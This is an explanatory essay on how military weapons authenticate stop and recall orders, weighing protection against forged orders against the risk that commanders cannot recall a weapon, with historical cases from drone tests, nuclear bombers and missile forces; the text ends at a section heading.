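# Anti-tampering protections and the power to recall weapons in military command and control

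## Why can protecting a weapon from enemy interference stop its own commanders from recalling it?

Command and control is the military term for the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders direct their forces, such as when a general radios a bomber wing to turn back. The nuclear version is usually abbreviated NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. Most messages sent through these systems order forces to act, but some are stop orders, which recall, divert, disarm or destroy a weapon already on its way. Armed forces also take great trouble to keep outsiders from commanding their weapons, because an enemy who can forge a stop order can call off an attack. But a weapon hardened against forged orders may also fly on when its own commanders try to recall it.

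Suppose a cruise missile is an hour from its target when headquarters learns the attack was a mistake. A commander transmits a stop order. The commander's rank and reasons have no effect on the missile, whose electronics can only test the radio signal they receive and act on the result. The missile turns away if the signal passes and otherwise continues to the target. An enemy trying to save the target would imitate the real order as closely as possible, so the test has to be strict. But real orders arrive weakened and distorted, so a strict test rejects some of them too.

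Making a receiver more tolerant of errors helps genuine stop orders get through, but it also makes them easier to forge. If the stop order is a secret string of 32 ones and zeros, and noise flips each digit with a probability of one in a hundred, a receiver that requires a perfect match will reject a little over a quarter of genuine orders. If it allows one wrong digit, it will reject only about 4 per cent. But it will then accept 33 different strings instead of one, so a forger's chance of success with a single guess rises from about one in 4.3 billion to about one in 130 million. Real designs reduce both risks much further through error correction and cryptographic checks, and the sender can repeat the order. Still, each extra attempt the receiver allows headquarters also gives a forger another attempt, and no check helps a commander whose code is out of date.

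A weapon's stop mechanism can fail in two ways. In a false stop, the weapon halts on a forged, stolen or stray signal although its commanders want it to continue. In a missed stop, it continues although its legitimate commanders have tried to halt it.

| | Weapon halts | Weapon carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Stop order is genuine | Successful recall | Missed stop |
| Stop order is forged, stolen or stray | False stop | Successful protection |

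Computer security makes a similar distinction between integrity and availability. *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing* (Borja, 2020), a study of the US land-based missile force, defines integrity as the prevention of unauthorised or inadvertent changes to a system, and availability as prompt service to authorised users. A false stop is a failure of integrity, and a missed stop is a failure of availability. How much each matters depends on the weapon. A false stop on a single conventional missile wastes the missile, but a forged signal that stopped every nuclear missile in a country's arsenal would disarm the country. A missed stop on one of those nuclear missiles could destroy a city by mistake.

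### Interference and protection

Jamming means filling a radio link with noise so that no message gets through, for example by placing a transmitter near the target that broadcasts on the missile's frequency. Spoofing means sending a false message that the receiver takes for a genuine one. An enemy who has worked out the message format could broadcast "turn back" in headquarters' name. Replay takes less skill, because an eavesdropper can record a genuine stop order during an exercise and broadcast it in wartime without understanding it.

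Authentication is the check that a message comes from an authorised sender and that nobody has altered or reused it. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes the check used when a US president orders a nuclear strike. The duty officer at the Pentagon reads out a sequence of letters, and the president has to give the matching response from a laminated card. Authentication is one part of anti-tamper protection, which is the hardware, software and procedures that keep outsiders from reading, altering or commanding a weapon. This protection covers the weapon's internal parts as well as its control signals. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the official US handbook on nuclear weapons, lists an "active protection system" on some warheads that automatically wrecks critical components when it detects an attempt to reach them.

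Authentication protects a link against spoofing and replay, but not against jamming. This limit is easy to miss because a link that nobody can forge sounds reliable.

A termination command can destroy the wrong aircraft even when no enemy is involved. Vehicles on test flights often carry a flight termination system, a receiver connected to an explosive charge or a cut-off, so that a range safety officer can end the flight if it goes astray. On 29 March 1999 a Global Hawk, a large US reconnaissance drone then in development, was flying a test mission from Edwards Air Force Base in California when it rolled onto its back at 400 miles an hour, shut down its engine, erased its classified data and dived into the desert. According to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*, a second Air Force team more than 100 miles away was preparing for another Global Hawk test and trying out the termination command. FlightGlobal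 (2000) placed the transmitter at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada and put the loss at $45 million. The two bases were in separate training areas, and the rules required users to coordinate frequencies only within an area. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999) records that nothing was wrong with the aircraft, which had received both the arm and the destruct command from a range not involved in the flight.

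The receiver worked as designed, but it had no adequate way to distinguish one team's command from another's. Older links of this kind relied heavily on transmitter power. The Range Commanders Council's *Enhanced Flight Termination System Study* (2002) explains that an FM receiver locks onto the strongest signal, so the ranges used kilowatt-class transmitters to keep interference out. High power overcomes a weak stray signal, but a signal's strength is no evidence of who sent it.

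In a second false stop, in November 2001, an inadvertent destruct action ended the flight of a Strategic Target System missile about 55 seconds after launch, according to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001). Tow (2011), in *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)*, lists both losses among the events that led the ranges to develop an encrypted termination link. The link's design guidelines required the chance of wrongly accepting a command to be less than one in a trillion.

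This gave much better protection against false stops but did little to prevent missed ones. In *An Autonomous Flight Safety System*, NASA engineers Bull and Lanzi write that encryption would keep malicious or mistaken commands from ending a normal flight but "would not overcome radio frequency interference risks". The ranges were moving to a frequency band shared with powerful military radars, which had already caused periods when a safety officer could not have sent a termination command to a vehicle in the air.

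Encryption also adds the risk that the receiver will reject a genuine command from the safety officer. Sender and receiver must hold matching keys, and a mistake in generating, distributing, storing or destroying those keys can cause a mismatch. The early record suggests that careful people can keep this risk small. By March 2011, Tow had counted about 80 ground and flight operations with the encrypted link and no failures. However, those were peacetime tests on home ranges, with nobody jamming the link.

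### The always/never dilemma, before and after launch

Nuclear planners had faced a version of this conflict long before, in deciding how to control launches. The political scientist Peter Feaver, whose *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) deals with civilian control of US nuclear weapons, called it the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise. The phrase has since entered official use. According to the Department of Defense handbook, insiders speak of the "always/never rule".

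Feaver set out the reasoning for the US Senate in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). Deterrence requires an enemy to expect retaliation even after a devastating surprise attack, because an enemy that could paralyse the arsenal by striking first would have a reason to do so. Yet one accidental or unauthorised detonation might start a war that ends a civilisation. Measures that ensure retaliation can make such a detonation more likely, and measures that prevent one can make retaliation less certain. If a president authorises lower-ranking officers in advance to use nuclear weapons, killing the president no longer prevents retaliation, but a confused officer can now start a nuclear war. Borja gives a more mundane example, in which crews could leave the physical launch blocks they use during maintenance in place every day. The missiles would be safer, but teams would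 need minutes or hours to drive out to the scattered silos and remove the blocks.

In a passage posted as *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the political scientist Scott Sagan credits Feaver with the phrase and concludes that the military commands have "been asked to do the impossible". That may be too strong, since the commands have managed some sort of balance for decades. Feaver treats the dilemma as something to manage continually, with no single best answer.

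Before launch, most protective devices keep a weapon inactive if a signal is in doubt. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being armed without the authorised code. The Department of Defense describes another kind of switch, the stronglink, which opens only for one pattern of long and short electrical pulses and locks in a safe condition if it receives any other. Making these tests stricter may reduce the force's reliability, but any resulting error would keep a weapon from exploding.

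Before launch, rejecting doubtful signals helps ensure that a weapon is never used without authorization. Once the weapon is in flight, the doubtful signal is the stop order, and rejecting it means that the attack goes ahead. Launch therefore creates a second always/never dilemma: the stop order must always work when the legitimate commanders send it, and never when anybody else does. Feaver distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that fails impotent, meaning that it cannot strike when it should, and argues that features which raise the risk of impotence could undermine deterrence. A recall receiver that an enemy might learn to trigger would be such a feature, but a commander who had just discovered a mistaken launch would want a way to recall the weapon.

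The two dilemmas also differ in how much time there is to resolve them. A crew on the ground with a garbled launch order can often wait for a repeat, but after launch the weapon keeps getting closer to its target during any wait.

Even before launch, permission to fire missiles is harder to withdraw than to give. Blair and colleagues consider a president who orders a limited nuclear strike and, fearing a loss of communications, also releases a universal code that unlocks the remaining land-based and submarine missiles. If the president then rules out further strikes, those missiles stay open to unauthorised launch until the codes change. Changing them often takes a full day at a missile base, and submarines can take days or weeks to return to port. Blair and colleagues conclude that no system can provide both the flexibility needed in war and complete protection against unauthorised launch.

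Feaver describes a further, human problem that he calls the paradox of control. The more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to find work-arounds, which the commanders may not know about. Any recall procedure faces the same problem. Crews may not follow a strict authentication rule in a real recall if it has slowed them down in every exercise.

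### Three ways for a stop to fail

A stop command may fail because it never arrives, because the receiver rejects it, or because the weapon has no receiver. These problems have largely different remedies, so the cause of a failure matters.

A stop order can fail to arrive for quite trivial reasons. On 23 October 2010 the five launch control centres of a missile squadron at Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with all 50 of their missiles for a little under an hour. Borja reports that one analysis traced the fault to a single badly seated circuit card, which jammed the channel the centres shared. The missiles were in their silos, where the centres normally send them a continuous signal that blocks launch commands from an airborne command post, the backup in case the ground centres are destroyed in a war. During the outage the centres could not send this signal, yet the missiles could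 still have responded to a launch order by radio. If somebody had managed to copy and broadcast the airborne launch command, which would have been very hard, the centres could not have prevented a launch. Nobody tried, but the outage showed that a protection that depends on a continuous signal fails when the channel carrying it fails. A report on a similar fault in 1998 had already recommended repairs, some of which the Air Force never made.

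More power, spare channels and better-fixed circuit cards can help when a message does not arrive, but not when it arrives without the right credentials. This happened on 20 February 1971 to the US Emergency Broadcast System, which warned the public and controlled no weapons. An operator at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado loaded the wrong tape for a weekly test and sent every radio and television station a real alert with the correct code word of the day, "hatefulness". The alert was authentic even though it was sent by mistake, because authentication checks only who sent a message. According to *For 40 Minutes in 1971, It Seemed the End Was Near* (Blakemore, 2017), the staff could not find the code word for a cancellation, and six attempts to cancel failed. More than 40 minutes passed before they sent a message with the right word, "impish".

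The physicist Sherman Frankel, in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), estimated that being able to destroy an intercontinental missile in flight would give leaders about 20 extra minutes to find out whether they had made a mistake.

They do not have those minutes, because today's nuclear-armed ballistic missiles have no receiver for a stop order. Frankel contrasted this with missile tests, which a range safety officer can end by remote command. The Department of Defense's list of devices for controlling the use of nuclear weapons includes coded locks, trajectory sensors and a system for disabling a warhead by hand, but nothing that would recall or destroy a missile after launch. A missile without a receiver stays in the right-hand column of the table whatever anyone transmits, so no enemy can cause a false stop, but every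 attempt at recall is a missed stop.

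## How does a weapon tell a real stop order from a forged one, and what should it do in silence?

If a weapon has a receiver for stop orders, its designers can choose among several tests that engineers have developed for nuclear locks, spacecraft and small drones. The tests use secret codes, tags computed from the message, digital signatures, and counters or clocks that catch old messages sent again. Each test makes a false stop less likely but adds a new way for a genuine order to fail. Designers still have to decide what the weapon should do when no message arrives.

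### Shared secret codes

In the simplest design, headquarters and the weapon hold the same secret number, and the weapon halts when it receives that number. Frankel's proposed abort code for missiles works this way and limits the number of tries. It needs very little computing.

Once headquarters broadcasts a stop code, anyone with a suitable receiver has it. If every missile in the force uses the same code, the first genuine recall lets the enemy stop the rest. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem on the ground. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), describes an early US lock deep inside the weapon, whose code a technician might learn while replacing the power supply. That ruled out using one code for all weapons. An alternative was to give each small batch its own code. This limits the damage from a leak, but headquarters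 must then store many codes and match them to the right weapons, and a commander who sends the wrong code fails to stop the weapon.

People also have to handle these codes, and the US weapons laboratories found that passwords of more than 12 digits were unusable in battlefield conditions. An organisation that fears locking itself out may also choose a code that is easy to guess. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, Bruce Blair reported that Strategic Air Command kept the authorisation codes of its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, though others say that these were only the use-control codes.

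### Codes computed from the message

A message authentication code avoids sending the secret key. The sender combines the message with the key in a fixed calculation to produce a short tag, which is sent with the message. The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and accepts the message only if the tags match.

*Nuclear Command and Control* uses a toy example to show how a poor authentication calculation lets an enemy turn a genuine order into a forged one. A commander and a subordinate agree that every order will be a three-digit number. Even numbers mean "Attack Russia", odd numbers mean "Attack China", and a genuine order leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. The remainder and the odd-even rule are the secret key. An enemy who knows the scheme but not the key has only a 1 in 337 chance of inventing an order that passes. But an enemy who overhears 12, the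 order to attack Russia, can forge an order every time by adding 337. The result, 349, still leaves a remainder of 12 but is odd, so the missiles go to China instead. If the two orders had been "continue" and "stop", anybody who overheard one could have sent the other.

Practical codes scramble the key and message together so thoroughly that seeing one valid tag doesn't help an enemy produce another. One example is MAVLink, an open standard for messages between drones and their ground stations. *Message Signing (Authentication)* explains that the vehicle and the ground station share a 32-byte key. The sender runs the key, the message and the time through a standard scrambling function and attaches the first 48 bits of the result as the tag. A single guess has about a 1 in 281 trillion chance of matching, well below the US test ranges' limit of one in a trillion. An enemy who made a thousand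 guesses a second would need about 4,500 years on average.

The weak point is again a key mismatch, which the operator may be unable to fix in flight. PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, accepts a new key only over a USB cable. According to PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing*, this prevents attackers from changing the key remotely. It also prevents the operator from doing so. MAVLink suggests that a ground station could still display the position of a lost vehicle whose key is corrupted, with the data marked as untrusted. This would help somebody find the vehicle, but it would not let the operator stop it.

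PX4 guards against lockouts in ways that weaken its protection against forged messages. Signing is off by default, and a vehicle without a key accepts every message. The key is stored in a file on the memory card, where anyone who gets hold of the vehicle can read it. Even with signing on, the autopilot accepts three kinds of unsigned message (radio link status, nearby aircraft and collision threats) because some of the equipment that sends them cannot sign. Stop orders still need a signature. Accepting them unsigned would let an operator with the wrong key end a flight, but it would also let anyone with a transmitter do so.

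### Digital signatures

If headquarters and its weapons share one secret key, each weapon contains what an enemy needs to forge an order. Someone who recovers an unexploded missile might extract the key and halt every other missile that uses it. Digital signatures remove this danger by using two keys. Headquarters signs orders with a private key. The weapon checks them with a matching public key that cannot produce signatures, so capturing the weapon does not let an enemy forge orders.

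*The New Synergy Between Arms Control and Nuclear Command and Control* (Forden, 2020), by a physicist at the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, proposes putting this check inside the nuclear warhead. The proposal is for launch orders, but a stop order could use the same method. The command centre would sign each order with its private key and encrypt it so that only the intended warhead could read it. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, US nuclear systems already use public-key cryptography for a related purpose, which is to prevent a technician who unlocks one bomb to change its battery from learning the code that unlocks them all.

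Signatures shift the danger to headquarters, where a thief who steals the private key can sign orders to every weapon that holds the matching public key. Forden would avoid storing private keys by generating them when needed from a physically unclonable function, a circuit with tiny manufacturing variations that a device can measure but nobody can reproduce. The circuit yields the same key each time, and a hacker who searched the computer's memory would find nothing to steal. But the circuit can't be backed up. If an attack destroyed the one at headquarters, the alternate command post could not sign with that key, so the weapons would have to carry the alternate's public key from the start.

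Damage to the weapon can also block a genuine order. In Forden's scheme, a warhead whose circuit has failed cannot decrypt anything. But a stop order needs little secrecy, so a designer could avoid this failure by signing the order without encrypting it.

Anti-tamper protection creates a similar hazard. Nuclear control devices destroy their secret codes when they detect an intrusion, and their designers work hard to ensure that nothing survives. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a device on airborne command posts whose protective explosion left chip fragments a millimetre across, so engineers rewrote the software to store each key in two parts more than a millimetre apart. In a weapon with a shared key, a hard knock or a faulty sensor might trigger such an erasure in flight, and the weapon would carry on, unable to check a stop order. A public key isn't secret, so the weapon doesn't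 need to erase it and only has to prevent an enemy from replacing it.

Signatures are also long (a common type has 512 bits), so noise is more likely to damage them. If noise flips one bit in a hundred, a 48-bit tag arrives intact about 62 per cent of the time, but a 512-bit signature only about 0.6 per cent of the time. Receivers therefore correct errors before they check the signature. The two steps have nearly opposite aims, since error correction finds the valid message closest to a damaged one, while authentication is supposed to make valid messages impossible to find without the key. If there is more noise than the error correction can repair, the receiver rejects the genuine order.

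### Counters and clocks

A valid signature does not show that an order is new, so receivers also need a way to detect replayed orders. Aerospace Corporation's *SV-AC-2*, which lists security requirements for spacecraft, recommends enforced message sequences and single-use numbers. The standard security protocol for spacecraft links uses sequence numbers, according to the European Space Agency (ESA). A satellite that has accepted command 57 will then reject anything numbered 57 or lower. If the main station fails and operators switch to a backup whose counter is still at 40, the satellite will reject their genuine commands too.

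Each signed MAVLink message carries a timestamp in units of ten microseconds. The receiver discards a message that is older than the previous one on the same link, or more than a minute behind the receiver's own clock. But some networks deliver messages out of order, so the receiver may discard a stop order because a routine message sent later arrived first. In a drone developers' forum thread, *Dropping signed packets on transports that don't guarantee packet order*, the advice was to resend any message that must get through. The standard uses a separate sequence of timestamps for each link, so traffic on a fast radio does not invalidate messages on a slow one.

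A vehicle may not have the correct time when it starts up. MAVLink recommends saving the time at least once a minute and restarting from the later of the saved time and the system clock. PX4 saves it when the operator loads a new key or shuts the vehicle down properly. Most people pull out the battery instead, so the saved time usually dates from the day the vehicle received its key, perhaps months before. The vehicle could then accept a message recorded since that day as new.

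If a vehicle's clock runs ahead, genuine orders look stale. The standard lets a vehicle take its time from satellite navigation if that is later than its saved time, so an enemy who spoofed the navigation signal to read an hour ahead could make the vehicle reject its own ground station. Each side moves its clock forward to match a later signed time. The ground station would therefore recover if it received a signed message from the vehicle, but jamming the return link would prevent this.

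A weapon could do without a clock by transmitting a random number for headquarters to sign. But this requires a two-way link, and the transmission might reveal the weapon's position. Simmons's *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* (1990) describes the same problem with mines that a country switches off by remote control to let a convoy through. The convoy's commander needs to know that the mines are off, but a mine that reported its status could give away its location. Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, had devised a way for the senders to check, before transmitting, that they had assembled the right code. This check catches mistakes at headquarters but cannot confirm that the mines received the signal.

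### Explicit stop orders and renewed permission

A designer also has to choose what the weapon does when no valid message arrives. Under an explicit stop order, the weapon carries on until it receives a valid order to halt. Under renewed permission, it needs a valid "continue" message at regular intervals and halts if one fails to arrive. Jamming can therefore prevent a recall under the first design and force a halt under the second.

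| Event | Explicit stop order | Renewed permission | Can cryptography prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy forges or replays a message | False stop, caused by a forged "stop" | Missed stop, caused by a forged "continue" | Yes, if the keys stay secret and the freshness check works |
| Enemy jams the link | Missed stop | False stop | No |
| Receiver fails or the keys do not match | Missed stop | False stop | No |

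Cryptography cannot remove the choice between these columns, because it proves who sent a message but cannot make one arrive.

Simmons's paper describes a version of each design for use before launch. In its example, a commander who fears an attack on headquarters gives the 12 officers of a missile battery the power to launch if any two of them agree, then wants that power back when the crisis passes. In one version, the missiles' codes change automatically, perhaps once a day, so the officers' power lapses unless the commander renews it. In the other, the commander sends a recall. When the battery enters it, the missile controller moves to the next code in a stored list and produces a number that the battery sends back as proof, since it could get that number only by carrying out the recall properly. Either version would help with the problem Blair and colleagues identified, of unlock codes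 that stay valid long after a president has changed course. But if communications fail, the first version takes away the battery's ability to retaliate just when headquarters may be under attack, and the second leaves the officers free to launch.

Laws and policies have long required some weapons to stop if they receive no further orders. A 1907 Hague convention, whose text the U.S. State Department has published, forbade unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid them. Nuclear bomber crews similarly turned back at a set point unless they received an order to attack. Under current US policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its set time and area must end it or get further input from an operator before continuing. If jamming blocks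 that input, the weapon has to stop. The directive also calls for anti-tamper mechanisms to reduce interference by adversaries, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), but these cannot keep a jammed link open. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the policy within 90 days, so it may soon change.

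A weapon's default response to lost communications can limit what it does without halting it. The earlier version of the Department of Defense directive barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from choosing new targets if communications failed, but did not forbid it from attacking targets an operator had already selected.

A designer who uses renewed permission must also decide how much silence to tolerate. Consider a missile with an hour to fly that is due a renewal every ten minutes, five in all, each of which gets through with probability 0.9. If one missed renewal halts the missile, about 41 per cent of intended attacks end in a false stop, even without jamming. If the missile halts only after three missed renewals in a row, the figure falls to about 0.3 per cent. But then a commander who discovers a mistake and stops sending renewals has to wait 20 to 30 minutes for the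 missile to halt, and one who discovers it in the second half of the flight is too late to stop the missile this way. Adding an explicit stop order would remove this delay whenever the link was working.

The default also affects how much an enemy gains by jamming. If a missile needs renewed permission to continue, the country under attack can save the target by jamming the link. If the missile continues unless it receives a stop order, jamming can only prevent its recall, so a country that understood the signals would not jam them. It might jam them anyway, since its operators may not know which of many signals carries the recall.

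### Dividing authority among several sites

If only one headquarters can send stop orders, it is a single point of failure and a single target for theft. An alternative is to split the authority among several sites. Simmons lists self-destruct commands to errant missiles among the uses for this arrangement.

Cutting the code into pieces is a poor way to divide it among sites, because a thief who steals half of a 32-bit code has only 65,536 possibilities left to try. George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently found a better method in 1979, called secret sharing. To require two sites out of three, a designer marks the code as a point on the vertical axis of a graph, draws a random sloping line through it, and gives each site a different point on the line. Any two of these points determine the line, which crosses the axis at the code. One point leaves every value of the code equally possible,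 so a site acting alone has no better chance of guessing the code than an outsider.

Suppose headquarters has a 90 per cent chance of reaching each of three sites, and each site has a 1 per cent chance of having been compromised by an enemy. The middle columns of the table assume that these events are independent. The last two columns add a 5 per cent chance that one event cuts off all three sites and a 0.1 per cent chance that one theft exposes all three.

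| Sites needed to send a stop order | Available, independent | Forgeable, independent | Available, with shared failures | Forgeable, with shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.999 | 0.0297 | 0.949 | 0.0307 |
| Any two of three | 0.972 | 0.0003 | 0.923 | 0.0013 |
| All three | 0.729 | 0.000001 | 0.693 | 0.001 |

If the sites are independent, requiring two out of three gets genuine stop orders through more often than relying on one site, and makes them about 30 times harder to forge. Requiring all three makes forgery rarer still, but more than a quarter of genuine stop orders then fail.

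Much of this protection is lost if the sites can fail together, as they may if they run the same flawed software or use the same satellite. The chance of forgery when all three sites must agree then rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand, and adding more sites would hardly reduce it. Borja notes that US launch orders can reach the control centres by separate telephone, satellite and radio networks, which guards against some shared failures, but a missile in flight has only radio. A stop order also still has to reach the missile's receiver, however many sites agree on it.

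Human checks can fail together too. In 2007 a US bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that were supposed to carry dummy warheads. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes how the storage crew used an out-of-date schedule, the ground crew did not look through the glass portholes at the warheads, the control centre did not check the identification numbers, and the navigator did not inspect the wing with the live missiles. The airmen had replaced the official procedure with an informal checklist, and nobody noticed for 36 hours that the warheads were missing. Five independent checks that each miss one error in ten would all miss the same error only once in 100,000 times, but these checks may not have been independent, because each person may have assumed that somebody else was checking. Officers at three sites approving the same stop order could make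 the same assumption.

The US government also wants to limit who can hold a stop mechanism. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum, departments must ensure that no company or other entity can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that US forces depend on. A supplier's emergency cut-off might prevent an accident, but it also gives somebody another way to stop the weapon.

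### When is a recall channel worth having?

A simple calculation puts the two kinds of failure on the same scale. Let *s* be the chance that a launched weapon ought to be stopped, *m* the chance that an attempt to stop it fails, and *f* the chance that a weapon which ought to continue halts anyway. Let *L* be the loss from an attack that should have been stopped, and *K* the loss from a false stop. Without a recall channel every weapon carries on, so adding one saves *L* whenever it stops a mistaken attack and costs *K* whenever it halts an intended one. It is worth having, leaving aside the cost of building it, when

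*s*(1 − *m*)*L* > (1 − *s*)*fK*.

If one launch in a hundred is a mistake, one attempted stop in twenty fails, and the two losses are equal, then *f* must be below about 0.0096. The channel does not have to be very reliable, since the limit on *f* would only fall to about 0.005 if half of all stop attempts failed. These inputs are illustrative, and *s* is especially hard to estimate, because no country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another by mistake. If only one launch in a thousand were a mistake, the limit would fall to about a tenth of its value.

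For the three-site figures without shared failures, the result under this rule depends on how many sites must agree to a recall. This assumes that the enemy uses any code it can forge and that no other false stops occur. With *s* at 0.01 and equal losses, a channel that any one site can operate does more harm than good, because its false-stop rate of 0.0297 is about three times the limit. Requiring two sites works best at these values. If the loss from a false stop is more than about eight times the loss from a mistaken attack, requiring all three is better, even though it misses more genuine recalls.

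The same reasoning applies to a weapon in silence. If a link is as likely to fail after a mistaken launch as after an intended one, halting is the better default when *sL* is greater than (1 − *s*)*K*. If one launch in a hundred is mistaken, a mistaken attack would have to be more than 99 times as harmful as a false stop. That is plausible for a single nuclear missile, because a mistaken attack could start a war while a false stop wastes one missile. It is much less plausible if an enemy can jam the whole force at once.

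A stolen code that works on every missile raises *K* in the same way. If *K* is a hundred times *L*, the limit on *f* falls to about one in ten thousand or lower. The two-site design exceeds that limit even if its sites are independent. The three-site design meets it if its sites are independent, but exceeds it by more than a factor of ten if there is a one in a thousand chance that a single theft exposes all three. A longer code would not help, because the enemy has stolen the code, not guessed it. Separate codes for each missile, stored in different places, would reduce the damage from any one theft.

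## How could nuclear bombers be recalled, and what could defeat the recall?

In the late 1950s and 1960s, American nuclear bomber crews could take off towards their targets with instructions to return unless they received an order to attack. Jamming that blocked this order could send the bombers home against the president's wishes. Once crews had received the order, they flew on unless they were recalled, so jamming, a broken receiver or a crew's distrust of the recall message could keep a president from calling them back.

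### Positive control

After the Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in 1957, Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers, feared losing them on the ground. It began cutting the time it needed to launch them from two hours to 15 minutes, the warning it expected before a missile strike. According to Time's *Fail Safe*, SAC learned to get bombers airborne within seven minutes of the klaxon and was designing slip-on shoes to save crews the seconds spent tying laces. But a warning could be false, and if SAC waited to confirm it, the bombers might be destroyed before they took off.

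SAC's solution was to separate taking off from attacking. Under positive control, a force may attack only after receiving an authenticated order, even if it is already in the air. This was first called Fail Safe, after the engineering rule that a device should do little or no harm when it fails. *Time* gave the example of the dead man's throttle, which stops a train if the driver collapses and lets go. President Eisenhower approved the system in 1958, according to *Launch on Warning* (Burr, 2001), a history drawn from declassified documents.

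Two sources give most of the procedure. One is Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, from 1958. The other is a secret SAC checklist from 1964, which the National Security Archive, in *How the Strategic Air Command Would Go to Nuclear War* (2019), published and explained. The steps were roughly these:

1. Radar shows something that nobody can identify. SAC's commander declares an alert from the headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska, and sends the bases a coded launch order. On the 1964 checklist the order for aircraft on daily alert was "Red Dot 1".
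2. The crews take off and fly to a point short of Soviet territory, which varies with the mission. SAC called it the fail-safe point or positive control point. Crews may not arm their weapons before they pass it.
3. If the alarm turns out to be false, headquarters calls the bombers home. Time expected this to happen long before they reached the point.
4. Crews who reach the point without an attack order go no further. In the 1958 accounts they turn round. In the account based on the 1964 checklist they circle, partly so that Soviet leaders will see them and back down.
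5. If the president decides to attack, SAC broadcasts a second coded order, "Red Dot 4". The crews authenticate it and fly on to their targets.

Crews that heard nothing were to turn back, because a needless return did little harm, while a mistaken attack could start a nuclear war. The Air Force's chief of staff made this case to the Joint Chiefs in 1958, in *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. He expected future warning radars to pick up false targets. Nobody could turn back missiles launched on such a warning, but bombers could wait in the air "without the slightest risk". On 1 March he had already told SAC to launch its alert force automatically in a defence emergency.

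From 1961 SAC also routinely kept armed B-52 bombers in the air, with 65 aloft at any time during the Cuban missile crisis. Two bombers on these flights crashed, in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and spread radioactive debris (Burr, 2010). SAC ended the flights after the second crash.

### Jamming the attack order

The Air Force had tested whether it could reach its crews in flight, and 95 per cent of the aircraft received the "go" word. The chief of staff presented this as a success and expected to get close to 100 per cent. At that rate, however, one crew in twenty would have wrongly abandoned a real attack, even without enemy interference.

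Those tests took place in peacetime. In a war, the Soviet Union could have tried to send more of the bombers home by jamming the order. This was harder because the bombers circled at the control point instead of turning round at once. SAC could keep repeating the order for as long as they had fuel, so the Soviets would have had to keep jamming it.

SAC could also add transmitters. From February 1961 it kept a command post in the air in case a strike destroyed its headquarters, and it had other aircraft to relay radio messages. Another option was to send the attack order while the bombers were still on the ground. The National Security Archive presumes that SAC would have done so after a surprise attack, and that the crews would then have flown straight to their targets without pausing at the control point or needing another message. Jamming could no longer make them turn back by blocking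 the order, but they would also no longer turn back by default if they heard nothing.

### Recall after an attack order

Some bombers needed up to 12 hours to reach their targets, so a president who had ordered an attack might have had time to reconsider. Witnesses disagree about whether he could have recalled the bombers.

Time reported in 1958 that headquarters could reverse the order at any moment until the bombs fell, and General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the system foolproof. This was a public assurance, made while the Soviet Union was attacking the flights in its propaganda.

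Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans in the early 1960s, remembered it differently. In the interview *Once Fired, There's No Calling a Nuke Back* (theAnalysis.news, 2018), he said that neither SAC nor the forces in the Pacific had any way to send an authenticated stop order. *Dr. Strangelove and the Insane Reality of Nuclear Command and Control* (The Diplomat, 2018) reports that crews also had instructions to disregard unauthenticated orders to stand down. If both are right, a president could have broadcast a recall, but no crew would have obeyed it.

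Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, told The Diplomat that Ellsberg might be right about the late 1950s but not about later years. He said that for much of the 1960s and afterwards, the Sealed Authenticator System, the sealed material that crews use to check an order, included termination codes, and headquarters could recall bombers that had passed the control point. He used to inspect these codes for tampering when crews changed over. But Blair served with Minuteman missiles in the early 1970s, according to the Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Research Scholar Bruce Blair*. His inspections are therefore good evidence that missile crews then held termination codes, which could have halted launches that hadn't yet happened, but weaker evidence about what bomber crews carried ten years earlier.

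The 1964 checklist is inconclusive. It includes a message called Red Dot 7, "Strike Execution Big Jump", which the National Security Archive thinks may have been a terminate order, although the name sounds more like an order to attack.

SAC probably had no authenticated recall in the late 1950s and acquired one at some point in the 1960s, but this is a guess from thin evidence. SAC's records from the 1960s and early 1970s were still largely classified when Burr surveyed the documents in 2001, and no crew ever received a real attack order that might have tested the recall procedure.

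Ellsberg heard two reasons for having no stop code. One was that the Soviet Union might learn it and turn the whole bomber force back. This fear explains why SAC might trust a code to start an attack but not to end one. The Soviet Union would have had little reason to send a stolen attack code, since the bombers would have attacked its own cities, but it could have saved those cities by broadcasting a stolen stop code once.

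The other reason, Air Force officers told Ellsberg, was that a president might get cold feet during the long flight or accept a Soviet surrender, and they did not want him to have second thoughts. Better authentication could not have met this objection, because the officers wanted to shut out the legitimate commander. This account depends on Ellsberg's memory of private conversations more than 50 years earlier, but if it is accurate, the danger of spoofing was partly a pretext.

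### The CRM 114
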